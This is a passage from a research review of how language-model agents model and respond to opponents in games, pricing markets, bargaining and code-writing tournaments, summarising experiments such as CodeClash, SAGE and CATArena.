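The models made poor use of even the simple beliefs. In about 95% of 1,000 games with two actions, the best response to the decoded belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. The 95% includes very small gains, but the average difference was large. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34, but would have scored about 97 if it had acted on its decoded belief. This belief-action gap also appeared when the researchers used the beliefs the models stated in words instead of the decoded ones.

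Part of the gap comes from the models' bias toward the option labeled A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. The bias persisted even when the prompt listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

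A model may not use a belief that a probe can decode from its activations. To test whether it does, the researchers steered each model towards a different belief about its opponent by adding numbers to its activations in the direction the probe had found. They then compared its play with how it played when that belief was true. In the games with two actions, steering moved play towards that target in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%. In poker, gpt-oss 20B stayed at about chance. The belief therefore has a weak causal influence on the move.

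The weak effect has two possible explanations. The model may have the right belief but choose a poor move from it, or it may choose moves using other information that the probe only partly captures. Another result supports the second explanation. When a model had to work out from payoff tables how each opponent type would play, probes were least able to identify the type, yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response in 94% of games. It could have used the opponent's past moves to choose a good reply without identifying the type. Either way, the models had enough information to play much better than they did.

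### Following beliefs through a reasoning trace

The prompts in the two-action games required a single-letter reply, so the models could not reason in writing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, studies a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before each move. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. At each move, it saw the previous ten rounds.

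The researchers cut each reasoning trace off after every sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which type of opponent is this, and what will you play? They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Comparing the answers before any reasoning with those after the full trace gives these results:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
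|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped greatly against an opponent that always cooperates, where the model has to recognise that defection is safe. Against the random player, the model usually found the best move without identifying the opponent, because defecting is also the best choice for a player that knows nothing about its opponent. The high figure for grim trigger is misleading because defecting becomes the best remaining move once the model itself has set off the punishment.

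Reasoning made play worse only against tit-for-tat, where the step that failed was keeping a correct belief. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had made the right one earlier in the trace and then abandoned it. In one example, it had settled on tit-for-tat, but after rereading an old defection of its own, it dropped the idea within a few sentences and began to favour defecting. As the matches went on, the model also expressed less doubt, whether or not its belief was right.

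Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting, so the model could not have avoided some of these errors from the history alone. It could, however, have tested the difference by cooperating once. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so continuing to defect is worth $1/(1-0.7) \approx 3.3$ points on average. Returning to cooperation is worth 7 points if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, while a single cooperative move loses one point if the opponent always defects. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The model instead became more likely to defect as the match went on, so the history continued to fit both opponents.

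The timing suggests that beliefs about the opponent guide moves. In a typical trace, the identification of the opponent settled 29% of the way through when the opponent always defected and 88% when it played tit-for-tat, while the choice of move settled only at about 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. But the change in belief may not cause the change in move, since both could follow from the same rereading of the history.

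To test causation, the researchers deleted one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and measured how much its predictions for the later sentences changed. In one round, deleting the remark that the opponent had been cooperating consistently strongly affected the sentences where the model settled on its identification of the opponent. The written reasoning therefore affects the reasoning that follows. This test provides less direct evidence than steering about the step from belief to action, because it did not change the belief alone and observe the final move.

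The researchers also found ideas in the activations that the model had not written down. They used a tool that estimates which words an activation makes more likely later in the text. In one match, words such as "exploit" appeared in the tool's output 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote anything similar. Across all matches, words about being exploited appeared in the activations but not in the written reasoning in 74% of rounds. The researchers did not test whether removing these ideas changed play, so the ideas may have had no effect on it.

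### Why the weak link differs between studies

| Study | Models | Weakest link | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Mixtral | Prediction to move | Supplying the opponent's actual move left a gap |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | History to belief | Supplying true beliefs nearly removed the errors |
| *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss | Belief to move | Steering had a weak effect |
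| *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* | DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion-parameter version | Keeping a correct belief | Deleting sentences changed later reasoning, with no direct test of the move |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An opponent that always plays Rock is trivial to predict, so almost any failure against it must come from choosing the wrong response. ToM2 is harder to predict because it changes its play as it learns about the agent, but with only two actions, responding to a good forecast is easy. The models also differ in whether they reason before they answer. Writing out a belief and then a response to it gives the model a chance to connect the two, although a long reasoning trace also gives it more chances to abandon a correct belief.

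Results from newer models support this account. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering. They described their opponents more accurately than models that answered at once, and showed little of the bias towards one letter. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first, almost closed the belief-action gap in games with two actions. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of them. The gap partly returned in games with three actions, where the figure was 28.1%.

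Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, report a much larger gap in cooperative tasks in a simulated house, where agents have different private information and can send few messages. On the hard set of tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on questions about what their partners knew, but no model succeeded on all three attempts at any task. The researchers had checked that agents could complete every task when they shared all the private information, so difficulty finding or moving objects does not fully explain the failures.

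That comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares an average over single attempts with success in all three of three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of the hard tasks and answered 44.2% of the questions. The researchers also built the hard set mainly from examples that current models failed to complete, which favours tasks where the difficulty lies in acting. On the standard set, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions.

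## Giving agents a summary or profile of the opponent

When GPT-5.4 received its opponent's true belief in hide-and-seek, most of its errors disappeared. The belief was an inference that the agent would otherwise have had to make itself, rather than a record of moves or a full strategy. Researchers have also tried other summaries, including tables of past results, labels such as "hardline", and estimates of an opponent's playing style. The programs that Rahmani and colleagues' models reconstructed from observed moves come closer to the full strategy. A summary can save the agent work, but it can also leave out something the agent needs. Most of the experiments use simulated pricing and bargaining.

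### Pricing with raw and summarised histories

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had Gemini 3 Flash set prices in two simulated markets. In one, two sellers offer identical goods, and the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 customers, or half of them if prices are equal. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and customers pay at most 0.36. If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 130 per period. A seller that cuts its price by one step, to 0.347, earns 247 and leaves its rival with nothing. This gives the sellers a reason to undercut each other until the price reaches 0.126 or less, where the single-period equilibria lie. But as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a seller may give up this gain to avoid retaliation, so a high price can also be a response to the opponent.

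The other market has two different products, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Here the single-period equilibrium price is 1.473, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at 1.925. The researchers put prices on a scale between these two points:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{\text{average price} - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}.$$

The experiment varied whether agents in this market saw a raw or a summarised history, and whether they could see their rival's prices. Two copies of the same agent played each other for 300 periods, with a prompt that made long-run profit the top priority. The raw history listed the agent's own price, sales and profit for each of the last 100 periods, plus its rival's price if visible. The summarised history had one row for each price the agent had charged, with the average sales, average profit and recent trend for that price, plus the rival's average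 price if visible.

The agents wrote notes to themselves as they played. The researchers searched these notes for phrases about the opponent, such as "price war", "retaliate" and "undercut".

| What both agents saw | Traces that discussed the opponent | Price index | Joint profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, rival's prices visible | 98% | 0.97 | 67.4 |
| Raw history, rival's prices hidden | 45% | 0.56 | 59.4 |
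| Summarised history, rival's prices visible | 82% | 0.53 | 59.4 |
| Summarised history, rival's prices hidden | 3% to 6% | 0.31 | 54.1 |

The share in the top row stayed between 96% and 99% when the agents had to choose from a fixed list of prices or give a probability for each price. The 3% and 6% in the bottom row come from these two kinds of agent, whose price indexes were 0.24 and 0.34.

Prices and profits fell along with discussion of the opponent, and comparing the four combinations of the two changes separates their effects. Each change alone roughly halved the price index. If the effects added up, both changes together would have reduced it to 0.12, but it fell only to 0.31, so the effects overlap. The evidence is stronger for the summary, because all five runs with it ended below the original agents' range. With hidden prices alone, the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93,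 and the highest was within the original agents' range.

How often the agents discussed their opponent doesn't fully explain their prices. Agents with a summary and visible prices discussed their opponent almost twice as often as agents with a raw history and hidden prices, yet the two groups charged about the same. Searching for phrases is also a crude way to measure reasoning, since an agent that never sees its opponent's prices has less to write about them.

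The layout of the summary may matter more. It groups results by the agent's own prices and loses most of the order of events, so an agent can't easily see that its rival cut prices just after the agent did. The agent needs that evidence to expect retaliation. The length of the history was not the cause, because agents that saw a raw history of only five periods still had a price index of 1.13.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean worse adaptation. A seller is close to a single-period best response if it could gain little in that period by changing its price while its rival's stays the same. The two sellers' possible gains added up to about 14 to 18 in the high-price versions, and to less than 3 when the agents had summaries and hidden prices. The agents with less information were therefore closer to a best response, but they earned less because their rivals also charged low prices.

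Both sellers always received the same kind of history, so the table doesn't show whether a seller would gain by being the only one to switch to a summary. Bichler and colleagues paired different agents in the market with identical goods, but they ran each pairing only once, and the results suggest no general rule. When paired with a raw-history agent, an agent with a summary earned 86% of the late profits if it could see its rival's prices and 25% if it couldn't. For an agent that gave a probability for each price, hiding the rival's prices instead raised its share from 66% to 71%.

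### Exploiting a rival without modelling it

The researchers also matched an agent against each of four standard learning algorithms (Exp3, BM-RM, UCB and PPO) in the market with identical goods. The agent saw only a summary of its own results and revised its price probabilities every 25 periods. The algorithms also learned only from their own results. Against each algorithm, the agent took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, averaged over ten runs.

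It did so by charging the lower price in 57% to 60% of the last 200 periods. Algorithms of this kind need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle on low prices when they play each other, so the ones in these matches were still experimenting with high prices when play ended.

The agent did not need a model of its opponent to do this. A simple program by Bichler and colleagues, which contains no estimate of how the rival chooses its prices, matched the agent more closely than a program that predicted the rival's price and responded to it. The simple program favours prices that have recently earned money, has a bias against raising them and keeps much of its previous behaviour. When it took the agent's place, its final prices differed from the agent's by an average of 0.020, compared with 0.042 for the program that predicted the rival's price.

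Faster opponents were harder to exploit. In a single run, an agent with a raw history and visible prices played against a "coin betting" algorithm, which uses the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. A similar agent took 84% of the profit against a fixed rule that always undercut the agent's last price.

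Bichler and colleagues suggest that online platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised market data. Simulations with a fixed demand formula, mostly using one model, can't show whether this would lower prices in a real market, where sellers also manage stock, sell many products and face changing demand.

### Opponent profiles in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion

A profile describes the opponent directly. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied profiles on GLEE, a platform where agents divide a sum of money, negotiate the price of an item, or try to persuade a buyer to purchase a product of uncertain quality. Their five agents combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5 and played 298,357 games in 15 days.

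The researchers wrote rules that assigned profile labels to an opponent based on its offers, messages and decisions. The seven labels were collaborative, accommodating, assertive, competitive–hardline, aggressive–adversarial, coercive–pressure and manipulative. An opponent could have several labels or none. Competitive–hardline was the most common label in bargaining (11.0% of games) and negotiation (44.6%), and assertive was the most common in persuasion (16.5%). In bargaining, the seven shares add up to 31.9%, so at least two-thirds of opponents had no label. Nobody outside the project has checked the labels.

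These games show which kinds of opponent the agents met, but not what happens when an agent receives a profile. The researchers tested the use of profiles in separate experiments comparing two versions of the agent. Both used the profile, but one also received "operational structure", a set of features drawn from the current state of the game and the opponent's behaviour so far. The experiments therefore measure the value of these extra features, not of the profile itself. The live experiments counted only games in which the opponent had already shown the most common profile for that type of game.

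In a simulator the researchers wrote, the extra detail changed the agent's choice of strategy in 10.5% of bargaining cases, 12.8% of negotiation cases and 63.9% of persuasion cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by 0.09 in bargaining, rose by 0.23 in negotiation and stayed the same in persuasion, where the agent changed its strategy most often.

The live experiments scored each game by its percentile among games with the same settings and role:

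| Live experiment | Games with / without the extra detail | Change in percentile score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, detail used to choose a strategy | 17 / 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to 18.6 |
| Negotiation, detail used to choose a strategy | 50 / 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to 12.2 |
| Persuasion, detail used to choose a strategy | 46 / 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to 10.2 |
| Persuasion, detail also used to produce the message or purchase decision | 93 / 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to 15.0 |

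In the first three experiments, an agent could choose a different strategy and still send the same message or make the same offer. The researchers therefore ran another persuasion experiment in which the extra detail could change what the agent sent. Before each move, they recorded what each version of the agent would do. The wording differed in 34.4% of cases and the action in 23.1%.

The payoff results are inconclusive because every interval includes zero. The last experiment stopped after 866 of 1,000 planned games. Its two versions also produced their messages by different methods, so even a clear gain could have come from the method rather than the information. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5.91 for persuasion, from the first 334 games of this experiment, alongside the bargaining and negotiation results from the earlier experiments. The persuasion result that matches those two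 is the loss of 1.5.

The opponents were other automated agents in games with fixed rules, so the results can't show how a company's negotiating agent would do if a wrong label damaged a long business relationship, or if the other side learned to imitate a favourable profile.

### Predicting a new opponent from a few games

A profile reduces an opponent to a few labels. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, instead predict its next decision from at most 16 earlier games, without seeing its prompt or code. Their method works as follows:

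1. It turns each past decision into a row of a table. The row contains the state of the game, the earlier offers and a numerical encoding of the conversation.
2. A small language model, called the Observer, reads the same public information and considers what the player will do. The method ignores its answer and adds some of its internal activations to the row.
3. A separate prediction model, TabPFN, receives up to 3,000 decisions by other agents together with the decisions from the new opponent's games. A marker shows which rows belong to the same player.
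4. TabPFN predicts whether the opponent will accept an offer, or what it will offer next.

The earlier decisions came from 13 frontier models playing with identical prompts. The new opponents were 91 agents students built at a hackathon, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but with different prompts and control programs.

The score for predicting acceptance is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. In bargaining, the best version's score rose from 0.666 with no games from the new opponent to 0.831 with 16. Without the Observer's activations, the score with 16 games was 0.791. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to predict directly from the same 16 games, scored about 0.77. For predicting the opponent's next offer in a $10,000 bargain, adding the activations reduced the typical error from $552 to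 $473.

Shapira and colleagues measured only predictions and did not use them to choose offers. An agent can predict its opponent well and still respond badly, as the early Llama models did. The method also needs many decisions from comparable games, which a company dealing with an unfamiliar supplier might not have.

### How SAGE turns past moves into advice

SAGE, a method that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested in three games, puts an estimate of the opponent's style into the prompt of the agent that has to act. The games were Leduc poker, Liar's Dice (players make claims about hidden dice and challenge each other's claims) and Goofspiel (players bid numbered cards for prizes). SAGE has four steps:

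1. Before play begins, an algorithm calculates an approximate equilibrium. At each decision, SAGE looks up how often this strategy would take each action and shows the percentages to the model.
2. After each game, SAGE compares the opponent's moves with the typical behaviour of six playing styles. In poker, for example, it uses how often the opponent bets, calls, raises and folds. It gives each style a probability, with a weight of 0.85 on the whole match and 0.15 on the last ten games.
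3. SAGE looks for up to three similar situations from earlier in the match. If the opponent behaved in a similar way then, the model writes up to two hypotheses for each situation about what it may have overlooked.
4. The model discards hypotheses that don't fit the present situation and chooses its move.

In one poker hand, the equilibrium strategy was to bet 84.1% of the time. Two aggressive styles were estimated to be most likely, so the model expected its opponent to bet too much. It checked instead (passed without betting) and won 14 chips.

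The agents played 60 games against each of six opponents, one for each style on SAGE's list. The table gives the average payoff per game.

| Agent | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Model with style estimates | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| Model with equilibrium advice | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

SAGE earned 46% more than the model alone in poker, 128% more in Liar's Dice and 90% more in Goofspiel. The best of the more elaborate agents earned 0.472 in Liar's Dice, only slightly less than SAGE, although the abstract presents the 128% as a gain over those agents.

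Information about the opponent helped most in Goofspiel, where removing the style estimates from SAGE lowered its score by 0.969 points per game. In Liar's Dice, the same change lowered it by only 0.061. The estimates were also less reliable there, and SAGE consistently misclassified a conservative opponent as random. Misclassification did less harm in poker, where SAGE confused two aggressive styles that call for similar play.

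The test favours SAGE because every opponent followed a style on its list. When SAGE played ten other game-playing agents at Leduc poker, it beat five and lost to five. Its largest loss, 2.97 chips a game, was to the model with only equilibrium advice. In Goofspiel, SAGE did cope when the opponent switched from greedy to conservative play halfway through a match. It earned a total of 298 points, compared with 57 for a version that used Bayes' rule without the extra weight on recent games.

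### Testing new strategies against past opponents

History-informed opponent awareness uses the past differently. In this method, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, call OASE, each agent plays from a short list of written rules, such as "bid 90% of what the item is worth to you". After a round of 20 games, the method revises these rules:

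1. A language model summarises the agent's own recent moves and results.
2. Another copy of the model uses that summary to propose four revised lists of rules.
3. The method plays each revised list and the current one against opponents' rules saved from up to eight recent rounds. Both lists face the same opponents and the same random draws in 64 paired tests.
4. The agent adopts a revision only if it earns at least 0.005 more on average. If several pass, the method also takes into account how different they are from the other agents' rules.

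The agent's own history guides the proposals, but the tests use the opponents' saved strategy texts. The method therefore needs much more information than an agent gets by watching moves, although the agent never reads the texts.

The researchers compared OASE with a method modelled on Reflexion, in which the agent revises its rules from its own results without first testing the revisions. Four agents played for 15 rounds in each of 20 runs. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, OASE's agents ended an average of 0.057 from the equilibrium strategy, compared with 0.133 for the other method's agents. In a market where firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 for OASE and 0.077 for the other method.

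These gains are in closeness to equilibrium rather than payoff, so they don't show that the agents exploited their opponents better. In the auction, OASE mostly kept the agents from drifting away from a reasonable starting strategy. It adopted 0.78 revisions per round across the four agents, compared with 3.98 for the other method. OASE also ran at least 256 test games per agent in each round, so the result could come from the extra testing, the saved opponents or the fewer revisions.

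### Saved inference or redirected attention

A summary might help because it saves the agent some reasoning, or because it reminds the agent to think about its opponent. The clearest evidence that it saves reasoning comes from SAGE, which earned 2.744 per game in Goofspiel using about 16,000 tokens. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that rereads long records of past play, earned 2.836 but used about 646,000 tokens. In Liar's Dice, SAGE earned slightly more than Hypothetical Minds with about 2% of the tokens. Part of the saving comes from the equilibrium advice that SAGE gives the model, which spares it some planning.

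The comparison with the model alone doesn't answer the question, because that model was given no earlier games. The style estimates therefore added new information as well as condensing it. The results of Shapira and colleagues are a better guide, since Gemini was given the same 16 games and still predicted less accurately than their method. But their method also learned from other agents' decisions, so its advantage didn't come only from how it processed the history.

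A summary may also redirect a model's attention even when it contains little information. In one of SAGE's poker hands, the most likely opponent style was a very cautious player, at 17.6%, when complete ignorance would give each of the six styles 16.7%. The model had almost no evidence that its opponent was cautious, but it reasoned that a cautious opponent would probably fold, so it bet. It won the hand, though the equilibrium strategy would have checked 99.3% of the time.

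To test whether agents use a profile's content or merely react to having a profile, researchers could give some agents a true profile and others a false one of the same length. If both groups improved equally, the reminder of the opponent would explain the improvement. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek version of this test, the content mattered. The same test could be run with SAGE's styles or the GLEE profiles.

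## Coding agents that revise their strategies between rounds

An agent can also write a program to play for it. The program plays hundreds of games against a rival's program, and the agent edits the code before the next round. Between rounds, the agent has time to search the game records and test its ideas, which should make adapting easier than for a model that has to pick every move.

Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had GPT-4o describe strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language and then turn them into Python code. Many of the strategies included functions that look for repeating patterns. They give two reasons for having models write whole strategies: models that choose one move at a time can miss even a simple pattern, such as an opponent that copies their last move, and people can read and test a written strategy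 before using it.

A program like this adapts during a match by rules the model fixed in advance. The model could also adapt between matches by editing the program, but Willis and colleagues didn't test that. GPT-4o wrote its strategies without seeing any opponent. In one condition, it criticised and rewrote each draft. The strategies meant to be aggressive then earned 2.20 points a round against one another, up from 1.81, and 2.57 against cooperative ones, up from 2.09. So a program can improve without any information about its opponents.

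### Copying, improving and countering

A revised program can win more games because the agent copied a stronger program, fixed a fault in its own code, or found a weakness in one rival's play and wrote a counter to it. Fixing a fault, such as a bug that drove the program into walls, helps against almost any opponent. A counter helps against that rival but may hurt against others, and it is the only one of these changes that is clearly adaptation to an opponent.

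To tell a counter from a general improvement, researchers can test the new program against unfamiliar opponents as well as the familiar ones. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, did this in a three-a-side maritime game of capture the flag. Over 400 iterations, a language model rewrote strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, using a report of the results against each opponent. The researchers compared their own system, FAMOU, with two others. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the final programs had these win rates:

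| System | Five familiar opponents | Five unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve's programs did best against the familiar opponents and lost most of their games against the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar opponents may have been harder, but FAMOU's much smaller drop suggests that difficulty wasn't the only reason for the losses. FAMOU adds each new champion to the set of opponents that later programs must beat, and it doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion does worst against. FAMOU also used more computing. Each average comes from only three runs.

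A program may beat only familiar opponents even if the model didn't understand them. These systems keep the versions that score well, including those with edits that suit a particular opponent by chance.

### One round of CodeClash

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, ran 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. Eight models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, met in pairs in six games, or arenas: BattleSnake, Core War, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Each pair played ten tournaments in every arena. A round works like this:

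1. Each agent edits its own code, with at most 30 turns in which to run commands. It can't see its rival's code, and it remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it saved in its files.
2. The two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times.
3. The software copies the results and match logs into both agents' files.

The prompt suggests that the agent test different versions of the program and write tools to analyse the logs, but the agent decides what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, followed by GPT-5 and o3.

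Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the agents' commands and the output to judge whether the edits followed from evidence, and compared its judgements with those of three researchers on 100 records. Most edits by the two Claude Sonnet models had some support in what the agent had seen. The other six models made unsupported edits in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%.

Many agents read the first lines of a single log and then blamed the defeat on something those lines could not establish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. It was also the only model that tested its changes in a majority of rounds (56%). GPT-5 tested its changes in half of its rounds, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a fifth.

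These figures don't measure how often an agent countered its rival, because an edit also counted as supported if the logs showed the agent's own program running out of food or timing out, or if the new version had beaten the old one in a test. The measure can also miss real responses to a rival. Notes are the agents' only memory between rounds, but the judge's instructions excluded old notes as support. An agent that noticed its rival's habit in one round, wrote it down and acted on it in the next could get no credit for doing so.

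Yang and colleagues also interpret results after losses as a failure to adapt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a round that follows a loss is more likely to be against a strong rival. An agent that wins 90% of rounds against three-quarters of its rivals and 14% against the rest would also win 71% overall, but only 34% of rounds after a loss, even if its chances against each rival never changed.

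A fixed opponent should be easier to counter, because the logs stay accurate. In another experiment, models tried to climb a ranking of human-written programs that never changed, playing seven rounds against each one they faced. No model reached the top. Most runs ended because the model failed to win the seventh round against an opponent, even though it had not lost most of the rounds.

It is unclear how high the models ranked. The paper's text gives GPT-5 mini's places, 57th of 58 in RobotRumble and 260th of 264 in Core War, as the best results. But these are more likely to be the worst, because GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating in the main tournament. If so, the best results were Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43rd place in RobotRumble and GPT-5's 201st in Core War.

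### Reading the rival's code

Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which three models received a copy of their rival's program from the previous round before each edit. Each pair played ten tournaments.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
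| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read its opponents' strategies least gained the most, and the researchers conclude that frequent reading doesn't necessarily bring an advantage. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment can't show whether reading helps an agent. Both sides could read, and one side's win is the other's loss, so if reading helped all three models equally, their win rates would not change. RevengeBench, by Rahmani and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent fixed.

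The differences could also be due to chance. Each model played only 20 tournaments, and in most arenas one program tends to win nearly every round of a tournament. If every tournament were completely one-sided, the standard error of GPT-5's win rate would be about ten points, more than its gain.

The game is given as Core War in the main text but as Halite in an appendix. Halite was probably the game used, because GPT-5 was already ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the code was hidden, and in the main tournament GPT-5 was rated higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Halite but much lower in Core War.

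### Sharing every program in CATArena

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2025, gives each agent the rankings, the logs of the whole tournament and the code of every other agent before the agent revises its program. The competitive games are Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge. A revised version of the benchmark added two tasks in which agents make code run faster.

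This set-up makes copying easy, and the scoring rewards it. The first score is a program's average win rate against the other agents' programs in round one, before any agent has had feedback. For the second score, Fu and colleagues play each agent's program from each round against every version that any agent produced in any round, and average the results for each round. They then fit a straight line to each agent's averages. The slope measures how quickly the agent's programs improve against all those versions.

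A counter to one rival hardly registers on this scale. With six agents and four rounds there are 24 programs, so each one has 23 opponents. If an agent goes from winning half its games to winning all of them against one rival's newest program, its average rises by only

$$\frac{0.5}{23} \approx 0.022,$$

or about two percentage points. Copying the strongest program in the field could raise it far more, although the copy would only break even with the original.

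In CodeClash, an agent faces the same rival for 15 rounds. It can win the tournament by finding a good counter to that rival or by improving in general, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

An earlier version of the CATArena paper reported separate scores for counter-adaptation and self-improvement, along with an overall learning score. In Texas Hold'em, the overall score was positive for 10 of 11 entries. In chess, it was positive for only two, and the agents' programs tended to get weaker over the rounds, even though every agent could read the best program. Fu and colleagues suggest that good Hold'em strategies are simpler and so easier to learn. The programs also chose increasingly similar moves over the rounds, most clearly in Hold'em, as would be expected if agents were copying each other. In the revised version, the researchers conclude that agents struggle to learn from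 other agents' programs and from their own results at the same time.

### Writing a program to beat a given set of programs

Other researchers ask directly for a counter. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, call their method LLM-PSRO. It keeps a growing collection of programs, and one iteration has these steps:

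1. Every program plays every other program 1,000 times, which gives a table of average results.
2. An algorithm uses the table to find an approximate equilibrium, a set of probabilities for choosing among the programs.
3. The method builds a "mixture bot", which picks one program with these probabilities before each game.
4. The language model reads the mixture bot's full code, including the programs inside it, and writes several candidates to beat it.
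5. Each candidate plays the mixture bot 1,000 times, and the best one joins the collection.

Bachrach and colleagues tried this on checkers with CodeLlama-7b, a small model, in 20 runs of five iterations. Each run started with three programs and ended with eight. The original three ended with about a quarter of the equilibrium probability, less than the about three-eighths expected if the new programs were no better, so the newer programs were stronger.

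This doesn't show that the model used the code it read. Step 5 picks the best of several attempts, which would improve the collection even if the model ignored its opponents. Repeating the experiment with the opponents' code hidden would have tested whether reading it made a difference.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* includes such a test. The method follows the same cycle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it can replace the opponents' code with a language model's summary of it. While the model's program is losing, the method can also give the model the program's score and request a better version, up to ten times. The researchers ran 20 iterations on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, then played the resulting programs against 43 hand-written bots that the model had not been asked to beat.

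| What the model received | Average points per match | Result against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No information about opponents, one attempt | 135 | −614 |
| Summaries, one attempt | 130 | −67 |
| Summaries, with revision | 99 | −32 |
| Source code, with revision | 160 | −38 |

Information about opponents barely changed the average for programs written in one attempt, but it made the worst loss much smaller. The model hadn't seen the test bots before, so this is a gain in general robustness. The table doesn't show how well the programs countered the opponents in the prompt.

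Whether source code or a summary worked better depended on whether the agents revised their strategies. The paper combines the two columns into one score by subtracting the worst loss from the average. In a single attempt, summaries scored 64 and source code scored −54, though the source-code result varied enormously between runs. With revision, source code scored 122 and summaries scored 68. The researchers suggest that a large amount of code is too much for an agent to respond to in one pass.

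The programs also adapt during a match. The one with the highest average in rock-paper-scissors runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move at once and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor that scores twice as well gets 32 times the vote. The best program in Leduc poker keeps track of how often its opponent folds. If that probability is $f$, the program values a raise at

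$$f \times \text{pot} + (1-f) \times \text{expected result if the opponent calls}.$$

Against an opponent that always calls, $f$ falls to about zero and the program stops bluffing. The strongest version of the method earned an average of 110 points over 100 hands against this opponent, while an equilibrium strategy earned 62. But against an opponent that folds whenever it can, the method earned 42 points and the equilibrium strategy earned 57. When a program can infer how its opponent plays, the model has less need to study that opponent between rounds.

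### Why agents may ignore the logs

Most of CodeClash's agents made little use of their detailed records of rivals' play. The logs run to gigabytes, which may be one reason, although the agents could have read more than they did. GPT-5 and o3 usually stopped after about 15 of their 30 turns, and no agent reached its spending limit of one dollar a round. Yang and colleagues did not vary the size of the logs, so its effect is untested. The closest evidence is the comparison of source code with summaries, which concerns opponents' programs rather than match records.

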